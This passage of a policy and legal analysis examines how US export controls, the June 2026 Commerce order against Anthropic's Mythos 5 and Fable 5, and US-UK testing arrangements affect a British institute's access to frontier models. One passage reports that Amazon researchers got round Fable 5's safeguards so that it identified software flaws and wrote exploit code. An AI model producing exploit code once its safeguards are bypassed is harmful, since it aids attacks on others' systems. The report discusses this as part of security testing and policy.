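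For a 2.1-terabyte file, that limit is about 133 kilobytes per second. A recording of a large model's internal states can take two megabytes per token, so a connection below the limit could carry only one token's recording every 15 seconds. Faster work would have had to go through the narrow interface. AISI would have owned a copy that its researchers could not freely open, which would have removed much of the reason for having one. It might have rented space from a cloud company with a suitable building, but it would then have given up some control over the machines too.

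If AISI could not meet the conditions, the developer could still have applied for a licence, with the presumption in its favour. BIS's licensing rules give officials up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. A British notice with a four-week deadline could therefore have expired long before the US government granted a licence.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet its storage conditions. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*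 reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule before its formal repeal.

The licence requirement remained in the EAR for the next 18 months, because an instruction to enforcement staff does not change a regulation. A developer that sent weights abroad in that period relied on an announcement that BIS could have withdrawn. The practical risk for a transfer to AISI was small, since the rule favoured Britain and the administration disliked the rule. A company that wanted to be safe could have followed the storage conditions anyway.

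The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, the deletions include the category for weights, the provision on weights trained abroad and the exception for trusted destinations. BIS kept its earlier controls on advanced chips and added the new ones on data centres. The repeal therefore removed both the restriction on weights and Britain's privileged position under it. If BIS controls weights again, it will have to make a new decision on whether to exempt British recipients.

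### The powers that remain

Weights of American origin are still subject to the EAR after the repeal. Most goods and technology subject to the EAR are not on BIS's control list, and exporters can send them to friendly countries without a licence. Ordinary model weights now seem to fall into this unlisted class, called EAR99. Some specialised models might be on the list. For example, it includes software specially designed to create or deliver tools for breaking into computers, which might cover a version of a model trained specifically for cyber-attacks. A general-purpose model with strong hacking skills is less likely to be covered, because its developer designed it for many other tasks as well. Even for listed cyber tools, an existing exception covers most transfers to Britain, including to its government.

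BIS can also use end-use controls to require licences for unlisted items because of what the recipient may do with them. An exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it knows that someone will use the item to make chemical or biological weapons. Testing whether a model could help a terrorist is not making a weapon, so a developer could send weights to AISI for that purpose without breaking this control.

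BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter saying that it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to such a use. The company then needs a licence even if it disagrees. BIS has already linked AI models to weapons, warning in May 2025 that supplying computing power to train models for companies based in China could be a sign of a prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq. To stop a transfer to AISI, officials might argue that spies could steal the weights in Britain and use them for biological weapons. The argument would be weak if AISI's security matched the developer's, but the developer would have to obey the letter while it disputed the reasoning.

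The November 2026 rule gave BIS another power to send such letters. According to National Law Review, BIS can use it when advanced chips, equipment containing them, or related software and technology might end up in a data centre that serves Chinese or similarly restricted companies. A letter forbidding a transfer of weights to a British testing institute would need a different legal basis.

BIS could also use a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that the control list does not yet cover but that officials believe offer a significant military or intelligence advantage, or should be controlled for foreign policy reasons. If BIS described a type of model in the Federal Register under this category, any company whose models fitted the description would need a licence to export them to any country except Canada. The control lasts a year unless BIS extends it. BIS already used the category in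 January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images.

BIS could also write a new permanent entry. The 2018 Act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments before a rule takes effect, and BIS relied on this exemption for the January 2025 rule. BIS could therefore impose a new control on weights within a British notice period, although officials from several departments would probably want to agree on it first.

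AISI could not count on an exception for allied governments under any of these powers. The EAR's License Exception GOV allows certain exports to agencies of cooperating governments, including the UK's, for official use. It can help when an item needs a licence because of an ordinary entry on the control list, but it does not override the end-use controls on weapons, including letters sent under them. For items in the holding category, only the part of the exception that covers the US government's own agencies applies. BIS can also make the exception unavailable for a new entry, as it did for weights in January 2025, when it allowed only the special exception for trusted destinations.

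### Three transfers to AISI

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with one trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens. At an estimated six operations per weight per token, the training took 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the old threshold. The table shows whether the developer would have needed a licence to give AISI the weights. It also covers a Google DeepMind model of the same size whose weights are already in London, and an open-weight model before and after its release.

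| Transfer to AISI | January 2025 rule as written | Non-enforcement, May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, sent from the United States | Licence needed unless AISI's storage met the conditions of the exception | Same requirement on paper, with no enforcement | No licence, unless BIS orders one |
| Google DeepMind model, already in London | Licence needed unless AISI's storage met the conditions of the exception | Same requirement on paper, with no enforcement | No licence, unless BIS orders one; possibly outside the EAR |
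| Open-weight model, before release | Treated like a closed model | Same requirement on paper, with no enforcement | No licence, unless BIS orders one |
| Open-weight model, after release | No licence | No licence | No licence |

For the closed model, the first two columns assume that no published model was equally capable. The last column means that complying with a British notice demanding the weights would not, by itself, break a published American rule on model weights. The developer would still have to check for any letter from BIS and for signs of a prohibited use. Under the January 2025 rule, a developer could have pointed to a published permission for transfers to Britain. Today it can point only to the absence of a restriction, which is more convenient, but officials could still impose one.

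Model weights can be subject to American law even when they are stored in Britain. Google DeepMind, for example, is a London-based AI laboratory with an American parent company. If Google trained a model in the United States, the weights are of American origin, and giving them to AISI is a transfer within Britain. If it trained the model in Europe on advanced chips subject to the EAR, the January 2025 provision on foreign-made weights would have led to the same result.

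The repeal has made the place of training much more important. Weights that Google produced entirely outside the United States are probably no longer subject to the EAR, because the repeal removed the provision that covered them. Their American content is unlikely to change this, since the calculation counts only content that would need a licence for the destination. BIS would then have little direct power over the weights, though the US government could still put pressure on the parent company. A model trained partly in Iowa and partly in Finland would be harder to classify, and a developer may not want to tell a British regulator exactly where each stage of training happened.

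Once the developer of the open-weight model has published the weights, the EAR no longer cover them and AISI can download them like anyone else. But AISI often wants to test a model some weeks before release, and weights do not count as published just because the developer plans to release them. Under the January 2025 rule, a developer could therefore have needed a licence or an exception to give AISI weights that it was free to publish the following month.

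AISI could also have retrained the published model without bringing it under the old control. Retraining all one trillion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 operations. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security put the limit for additional training of an open model at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher, while Mondaq gives 10^25 and 10%. Even the lower limit is more than 16,000 times the number of operations AISI would have used.

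## The June 2026 order that treated access to a model as an export

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a US licence to let any foreign person use its two newest models, even though the weights stayed on its servers. The Commerce Department imposed this requirement by letter, on the theory that giving someone access to a model is an export. It withdrew the requirement before any court had ruled on the theory. If the theory is right, a British notice requiring only supervised queries could conflict with US law as directly as one requiring a copy of the weights.

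### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that about 50 organisations had access. Glasswing partners had received an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April. Some accounts of the June order confuse Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, including one on Mondaq that says Mythos 5 was released in April.

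The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to US officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said the government then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's claim that the finding was minor and the government overreacted.

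Anthropic later tested the claim and reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also said that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them and found both versions extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is an interested party, but Sacks's description of a working cyber weapon is hard to reconcile with those results.

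Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an is-informed letter requiring a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Foreign persons are people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and organisations formed outside the United States. The requirement therefore covered Anthropic's foreign engineers in California as well as its customers abroad. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

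Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Bloomberg first made the letter public on 16 June. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). On 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration to explain the restrictions and say whether rival companies should expect the same treatment, Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post.

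### The exemption and the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying the company no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. All the listed organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A British engineer working for one of them could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the British government could not. The second letter did not exempt Fable 5.

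A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, by the company's own measurement. The German broadcaster DW, citing a Reuters report on the letter, said Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

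Mythos 5 took longer to return. Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for others, including international partners. In the second half of July, National Law Review still described the model as limited to approved US institutions. The letter of 30 June had already removed the licence requirement, so this limit seems to have depended on an understanding between the company and the government. By July, a British notice for Mythos 5 would probably have conflicted only with an American preference, and no longer with the legal prohibition that applied in June.

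The order of 12 June is therefore no longer in force. Commerce never published the letters in the Federal Register, and the public knows of them through leaks, press reports and Anthropic's announcements. If the department has since sent a similar letter about another model, outsiders may not know. The withdrawal also did not settle the legal question. Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", which implies that Commerce still thought it had been entitled to require one.

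### The legal case for the order

Commerce cited two powers. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and section 744.22 of the EAR allows BIS to require licences when an item might reach certain countries' military intelligence services. Either power could support the order only if the models were items subject to the EAR and using them remotely counted as an export.

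Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter and had to guess which powers Commerce had used. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which draws on the published letter, is much more sceptical.

#### Whether a model is controlled technology

Mayer Brown lawyers noted on Mondaq that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. They argued that because the EAR define technology by what it is required for, Commerce should have identified an item whose development, production or use required Mythos 5 or Fable 5, but it did not.

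This objection is not very damaging, because American-made weights are subject to the EAR even when unlisted, and section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR. Commerce could have been clearer, but a court might well accept that "the Claude Mythos 5 Model" included its weights. It is harder to say whether a user who never receives those weights has received the controlled item.

Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could instead argue that the model's answers are the technology. If Mythos 5 writes working attack code for a user abroad, the code may be information needed to develop hacking tools that the EAR control. The Harvard essay replies that Commerce restricted the models rather than particular answers, and did not say which controlled tools the answers would help someone make. It also argues that answers a model has not yet written are only potential technology.

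The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software, since so many people could use Fable 5. That is doubtful because the public could send questions to Fable 5 but could not obtain the weights or pass them on.

Commerce did not cite ECCN 4E091, the unenforced category for weights, which left remote use alone anyway.

#### Whether remote use is a release

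Commerce's theory is weakest here. The three BIS advisory opinions on remote use contradict it, and they were still on the bureau's website when the Mayer Brown lawyers wrote. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology. Seeing an item briefly does not necessarily do so, and the possibility of access is not enough. Someone using Fable 5 sees its answers, but not its weights, design or source code.

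The best argument Commerce could make in reply is that a user who can copy much of what a model does has in effect received it. A user can do this through distillation, which means sending a model a very large number of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it towards the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a deemed export. The comparison works best for foreign users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. For a user in London, a simpler objection to Commerce's position is that Anthropic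 had not sent the model anywhere.

Distillation also takes a huge number of questions. That might justify limiting bulk use, but it hardly explains why one question from a British evaluator is an export. Commerce could instead argue that, as a preventive measure, no foreigner should use the model until its safeguards reliably block dangerous answers. As Rozenshtein points out, Commerce would then have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, which Anthropic disputed.

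The Remote Access Security Act, the bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, makes the theory harder to defend. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026. The Mayer Brown lawyers think the bill implies that legislators believed BIS needed new authority to control remote use. The US government can reply that Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt about existing powers, and that a vote by one chamber in 2026 is poor evidence of what a 2018 statute means. That reply is fair if the bill is considered alone, but BIS had also advised for years that remote use was not an export, which supports the same reading.

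If the bill becomes law, this objection will mostly disappear. BIS could then restrict remote testing by foreigners on much firmer legal ground, and the US government could more easily block a British notice that required only queries.

#### Whether the interim-control power applies

Commerce has a good answer to the complaint that it regulated by private letter, because section 4817 lists informing a person that an export needs a licence as an example of an interim control.

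However, the power applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. That process involves several departments, including Defense, State and Energy, and a period for public comment. Kessler's statement that no interagency review took place is therefore a problem for Commerce. Commerce could reply that the departments need to identify only a general field, not each new model, and that BIS included artificial intelligence when it invited comments on possible emerging technologies in 2018. But BIS was listing candidates, and inviting comments on a broad field is not the same as identifying a technology to control.

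Even if Commerce is right about the process, section 4817, which authorises controls on exports, reexports and in-country transfers, does not make remote use an export.

#### Whether a military-intelligence rule can cover the world

Section 744.22 lets Commerce send is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The June order covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The Mayer Brown lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding a risk, but they call a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

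Commerce's best argument is that diversion often goes through third countries. A Chinese agency could use an account opened in Singapore or London, and Anthropic could not reliably tell where its users were from. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that fears of Chinese access contributed to the decision, although it was unclear which organisation had used Mythos or how. The risk of diversion could justify broad restrictions on a product open to the public while the company improved its checks. The argument is much less convincing for AISI, an allied government body whose testers Anthropic could identify by name. Commerce would have to explain how AISI's use created an unacceptable risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian military intelligence, and the letter did not explain this for any user.

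The order therefore probably went too far by controlling remote use by every foreigner. An order barring Anthropic from sending a copy of the weights to London would have avoided the strongest objection, because sending a copy abroad is plainly an export. Commerce would still have had to show that one of its two powers applied.

### The case that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, challenged the order in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. It asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government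 from enforcing it.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided whether access to a model is an export. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic worked with the government to get the order lifted rather than suing over it.

A future challenger would also find it hard to win, because the 2018 Act excludes decisions made under it from the ordinary statutory review of federal agencies. A company would generally have to show that Commerce had acted outside its powers or breached the Constitution. Showing that the department had weighed the evidence badly would probably not be enough.

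Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from certain controls. Commerce had not relied on that Act, which is the basis for most US sanctions, but the government could try using it for a future order. The Treasury already uses the Act to restrict some cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard essay, the Act would be an even weaker basis for an order like the one in June, partly because of the protection Legion invoked.

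### What happened to Britain

Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, asked the US government to exempt British nationals and companies. According to *UK Seeks Exemption from US Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (Ingham, 2026), his officials spent the weekend after the order phoning people across the administration. A source with knowledge of the talks told reporters there were "security issues to consider".

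The US reportedly planned to refuse Britain an exemption. A Trump administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country, even a member of the G7, would be "completely illogical", according to a copy of the Post's story on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). The Telegraph quoted a source who gave Britain "zero chance" of special treatment. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials expected any relaxation to apply globally. These reports rely on anonymous sources, but the later letters are consistent with them. Commerce exempted only American organisations on 26 June, then lifted the restrictions for all countries on 30 June.

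The official's reasoning made some sense for a public product, because if Fable 5's safeguards were faulty, they were just as faulty for British users. An exemption for British nationals would also have required nationality checks that Anthropic did not have. Neither problem would have applied to an exemption for AISI alone, since its staff test models to find such faults. The letter of 26 June showed that Commerce could exempt named organisations. The press reports describe a British request for nationals and companies, but do not mention a separate one for AISI.

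The order also affected other allies. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, but the order took it away within days. Narayan, the British AI minister, complained that the most advanced AI had been cut off for everyone in Britain "by a decision taken in another country", and used the episode to argue for British-made AI.

Whether AISI itself lost access is less certain. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister said AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release. Anthropic also named AISI among the groups that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Both statements concern the period before 9 June, so they do not establish that AISI could still use the models after the order.

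AISI is a foreign government body, so under the order Anthropic needed a licence to let AISI staff use either model. Anthropic announced that it had disabled both models for all users. The exemption of 26 June covered only listed organisations, all of them American, so AISI probably lost access for all 18 days. But developers often give evaluators separate versions and accounts, and neither Anthropic's announcements nor the minister's answer mentions what happened to any that AISI had. Chatham House includes foreign safety institutes among the groups affected by American limits on access, but it does not describe what happened to AISI in June.

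### What the order would mean for a British notice

If AISI typed a question into Fable 5 from London, the developer's response would be an export to a foreign person under Commerce's reading. Switching off the safeguards or retraining the model on Anthropic's servers would not change that. Sending AISI staff to San Francisco would not help either, because the order covered foreign persons inside the United States. Britain therefore could not avoid a conflict with such an order by asking to query a model instead of asking for its weights.

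A developer asked only for remote testing would still have a better legal position in America, because it could argue that remote testing is not an export. A company sending a copy of the weights could not argue this. But the developer would need a court to rule before the British deadline. Legion sued 11 days after the order, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later, before any ruling. A long prohibition would give a developer more time to sue, but could also leave it in breach of the British notice for longer.

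The length of that deadline could have determined whether compliance required a licence. Suppose a British regulator had served a notice on 9 June, the day Anthropic released the models, requiring remote access within 14 days. The deadline would have fallen on 23 June, when compliance required a licence. A 28-day deadline would have fallen on 7 July, a week after Commerce had withdrawn the requirement. For the first four days of the order, the regulator would also have had only Anthropic's description of its terms, because Bloomberg had not yet published the letter.

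A British notice might provoke such an order. If Sacks's account is right, Commerce sent the June letter after Anthropic had refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5. A developer that obeyed a British notice after the White House had asked it not to would also be refusing a US request, and US officials now know that a letter can shut off access the same evening. Other developers may prefer not to refuse such requests. On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced that, at the US government's request, its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of partners.

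## The partnership between the two institutes and the US claim to test first

Britain and the United States have a written partnership on AI testing, but it does not oblige either country to give the other access to a model. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before AISI did. The White House reportedly dropped the request in October after British ministers lobbied against it. The episode is the best evidence so far on whether a compulsory notice would damage or protect voluntary access.

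### The memorandum of April 2024

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. British governments use such memorandums for commitments they do not mean to be legally binding. The UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), is consistent with that practice, because it lists what the two sides "intend" to do. The institutes would develop a shared approach to testing, including common methods and infrastructure. They would explore staff exchanges and perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also share information about all their activities, subject to national laws and contracts.

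Those last conditions remove much of the memorandum's value in a dispute, because they leave in place the two obstacles that AISI would most need it to overcome. A developer that lends a model to the American institute can require confidentiality by contract, and the institute could not then pass the protected material to London. An American export order would limit sharing in the same way.

Official accounts differ on whether the partnership covers sharing models as well as methods and results. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* includes an agreement to "share model access". The British summary has no such commitment, and the only joint test it promises is on a publicly available model. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* includes a promise to share information about models' capabilities and risks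 but does not mention sharing the models. Michelle Donelan, who signed the memorandum for Britain as technology secretary, described to MPs only what the two sides "intend" in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

AISI's phrase might mean that each institute would help the other get models from developers. It can hardly mean that the American institute would hand them over on its own authority, because the companies own the closed models.

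### Joint tests and later arrangements

In late 2024 the institutes went beyond the one joint test they had promised, testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. They ran separate but complementary tests of the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and published the results together. Each institute needed the developer's consent to use the model, so the tests are evidence that the two governments shared methods and findings, but not that one could supply the other with a model its developer wanted to withhold.

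The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also describes the institute's later work on safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. In September 2025 the two governments signed a broader memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which again provided for the institutes to work together. It did not create a binding right to test models either.

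The American institute, by then renamed CAISI, separately expanded its access. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said its 2024 arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memorandums, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Both institutes depended on separate voluntary agreements with mostly the same companies. If a company stopped sharing with AISI, its agreement with CAISI would continue, and the partnership would not oblige CAISI to replace the lost access.

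CAISI has also become a weaker partner. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the AP that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting to the White House could give the centre more influence over who sees a model first, but critics fear that it could also expose the centre's findings to political pressure.

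### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump created the framework for the US to examine AI models first. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities.

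Under the scheme, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". It uses classified tests and consults other agencies. The developer can then give the US government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. For example, if the release to partners were planned for 1 October, the government's access could start as early as 1 September.

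An earlier draft, which Trump rejected in May, would have allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the American lobbying firm BGR. Trump also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department contains AISI's formal partner, CAISI, to the officials whom the scheme's designers had to consult. But the order left the NSA to decide which models the scheme covered.

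The order does not mention AISI or any foreign government, and it does not define "trusted partners". It links such partners to innovation and the security of critical infrastructure, which fits an electricity company better than a foreign testing institute. If AISI was a trusted partner, the order envisaged that US agencies could see a covered model up to 30 days before AISI did. Otherwise, the order did not determine when AISI could test the model.

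The order also bars reading its section on new models as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance. This gives developers limited protection, because a general clause preserves all agency powers under other laws. Commerce could therefore use export law against Anthropic later that month without contradicting the order.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes how heavily the voluntary scheme involves the government, with classified tests by the NSA and a review period managed by officials. The scheme was slow to take shape. In late June, OpenAI executives said no such framework existed yet, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, a copy of a press report. On 4 August, officials met technology leaders to finalise the process, but it was unclear whether the White House would publish it or how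 it would be enforced, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, meanwhile came to need government approval for the partners given early access, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relies on a CNBC report. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described wide uncertainty about the trusted partner programme. AISI would have found it hard to show that it met the conditions for joining a programme that confused even American companies.

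### From Mythos 5.1 to the reported request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The government was therefore involved in deciding who received Mythos 5.1, but the announcement does not show that the government had told Anthropic to exclude AISI.

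British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro, citing the Financial Times. The opposition politician Ed Davey raised the matter in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

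AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee later that month. In the letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US" had the model. This makes it less likely that Anthropic had singled out AISI because of a quarrel, although Anthropic never publicly gave a full reason. De Zoete added that AISI spoke to industry partners, including Anthropic, every day.

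He also defended the voluntary arrangements. Mint reports that he cited AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and credited "trusted relationships" with giving AISI access to models that marked major advances across the industry. His letter was a fair reply to anyone who thought AISI had lost all access, but he did not explain what AISI could do if a company it trusted had to choose between the UK and US governments.

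On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports that the stated purpose was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

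This reason has some force, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in American government networks, and officials would want to repair them before many other people could look. But it better justifies delaying a wide release than excluding a small allied institute. Approved American organisations already had Mythos 5.1, and each was another possible source of a leak. The US government may have worried specifically about a foreign government learning of these weaknesses, but the officials quoted in the press did not say so.

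The executive order's preview period does not explain AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 very well either. That period comes before a developer releases a model to trusted partners, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to American partners by 1 September. If the order's scheme applied to the model at all, the preview was already over, and AISI lacked access because nobody had approved it as a partner.

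The date of the request is not public, so its connection with Mythos 5.1 is uncertain. Anthropic might have acted on it before 1 September, or the White House might have made it later and turned an existing practice into a general one. ITPro linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. If the request covered these models, AISI lost the chance to test them before launch but could still have examined the public versions.

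### A request described as a ban

Politico and Reuters described a request, but several other reports used stronger words. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing their latest models. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg story, described a policy that required White House approval.

The public evidence fits a request better than a legal ban. No published regulation or order forbade the companies from sharing models with AISI that month. They may have received a private letter like those of June, but the senior official who defended the practice to Politico called it a policy, and the remarks quoted in the press do not mention any legal power. A developer that ignored the request would therefore probably not have broken American law, though its executives would have remembered that Commerce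 had issued an export order at 90 minutes' notice in June.

### Whether US agencies had always gone first

The same official said the White House had made the request "because they're American companies" and that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model", which is a broader claim than the record supports.

The Cabinet Office confirmed to ITPro that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. This disproves the official's claim if it meant that AISI had always had to wait until a new model was public. The claim could still be true if it meant only that US agencies had always started first, because they could have finished testing Astra before AISI began, with both done before the launch. Neither government has published the dates of its tests.

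The US claim to test first is harder to reconcile with earlier models. AISI had Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release on 9 June. A full 30-day preview would have had to start on 10 May, more than three weeks before Trump signed the order. A shorter or informal preview was possible, but the scheme did not yet exist.

The White House made its request about GPT-5.6 by 25 June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office asked OpenAI to limit the model to partners approved by the government. Axios calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A policy of making such requests was therefore about three months old when the official described it. According to TechCentral.ie, the August process also left out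 open models, such as those Meta and Nvidia were developing.

| Model | AISI's access before release | Known US involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Yes | The preview scheme did not yet exist |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI tested it, but the date is not public | The White House asked OpenAI to limit early access to approved partners |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | Anthropic was coordinating wider access with the US government |
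| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | The order in which the two governments tested it is not public |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Not confirmed | ITPro linked them to the September request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | AISI was testing it by 12 October | The September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic |

The official's statement more plausibly describes what the White House wanted by September for the strongest closed models. Even then, the White House had not applied the practice to AISI consistently enough for a British regulator to plan around it.

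### The reversal of October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. According to a Reuters account of the story, carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could now give AISI early access without "running afoul" of the administration. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

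Narayan announced the result in a speech at Imperial College London the next day. He said the government had worked with the US government and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The wording was careful, since ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything other than Mythos 5.1, as The Indian Express points out. He credited talks at the United Nations in New York and a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. According to NDTV Profit, the Telegraph reported that Narayan himself had lobbied for the reversal.

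Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access matches the gap between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The interruption may have been longer, because nobody has published the date of the request. AISI may have been without access to Mythos 5.1 for 41 days when Narayan spoke. He named Gemini 4 Argon among the models under test but did not list the others, so it is unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 by then.

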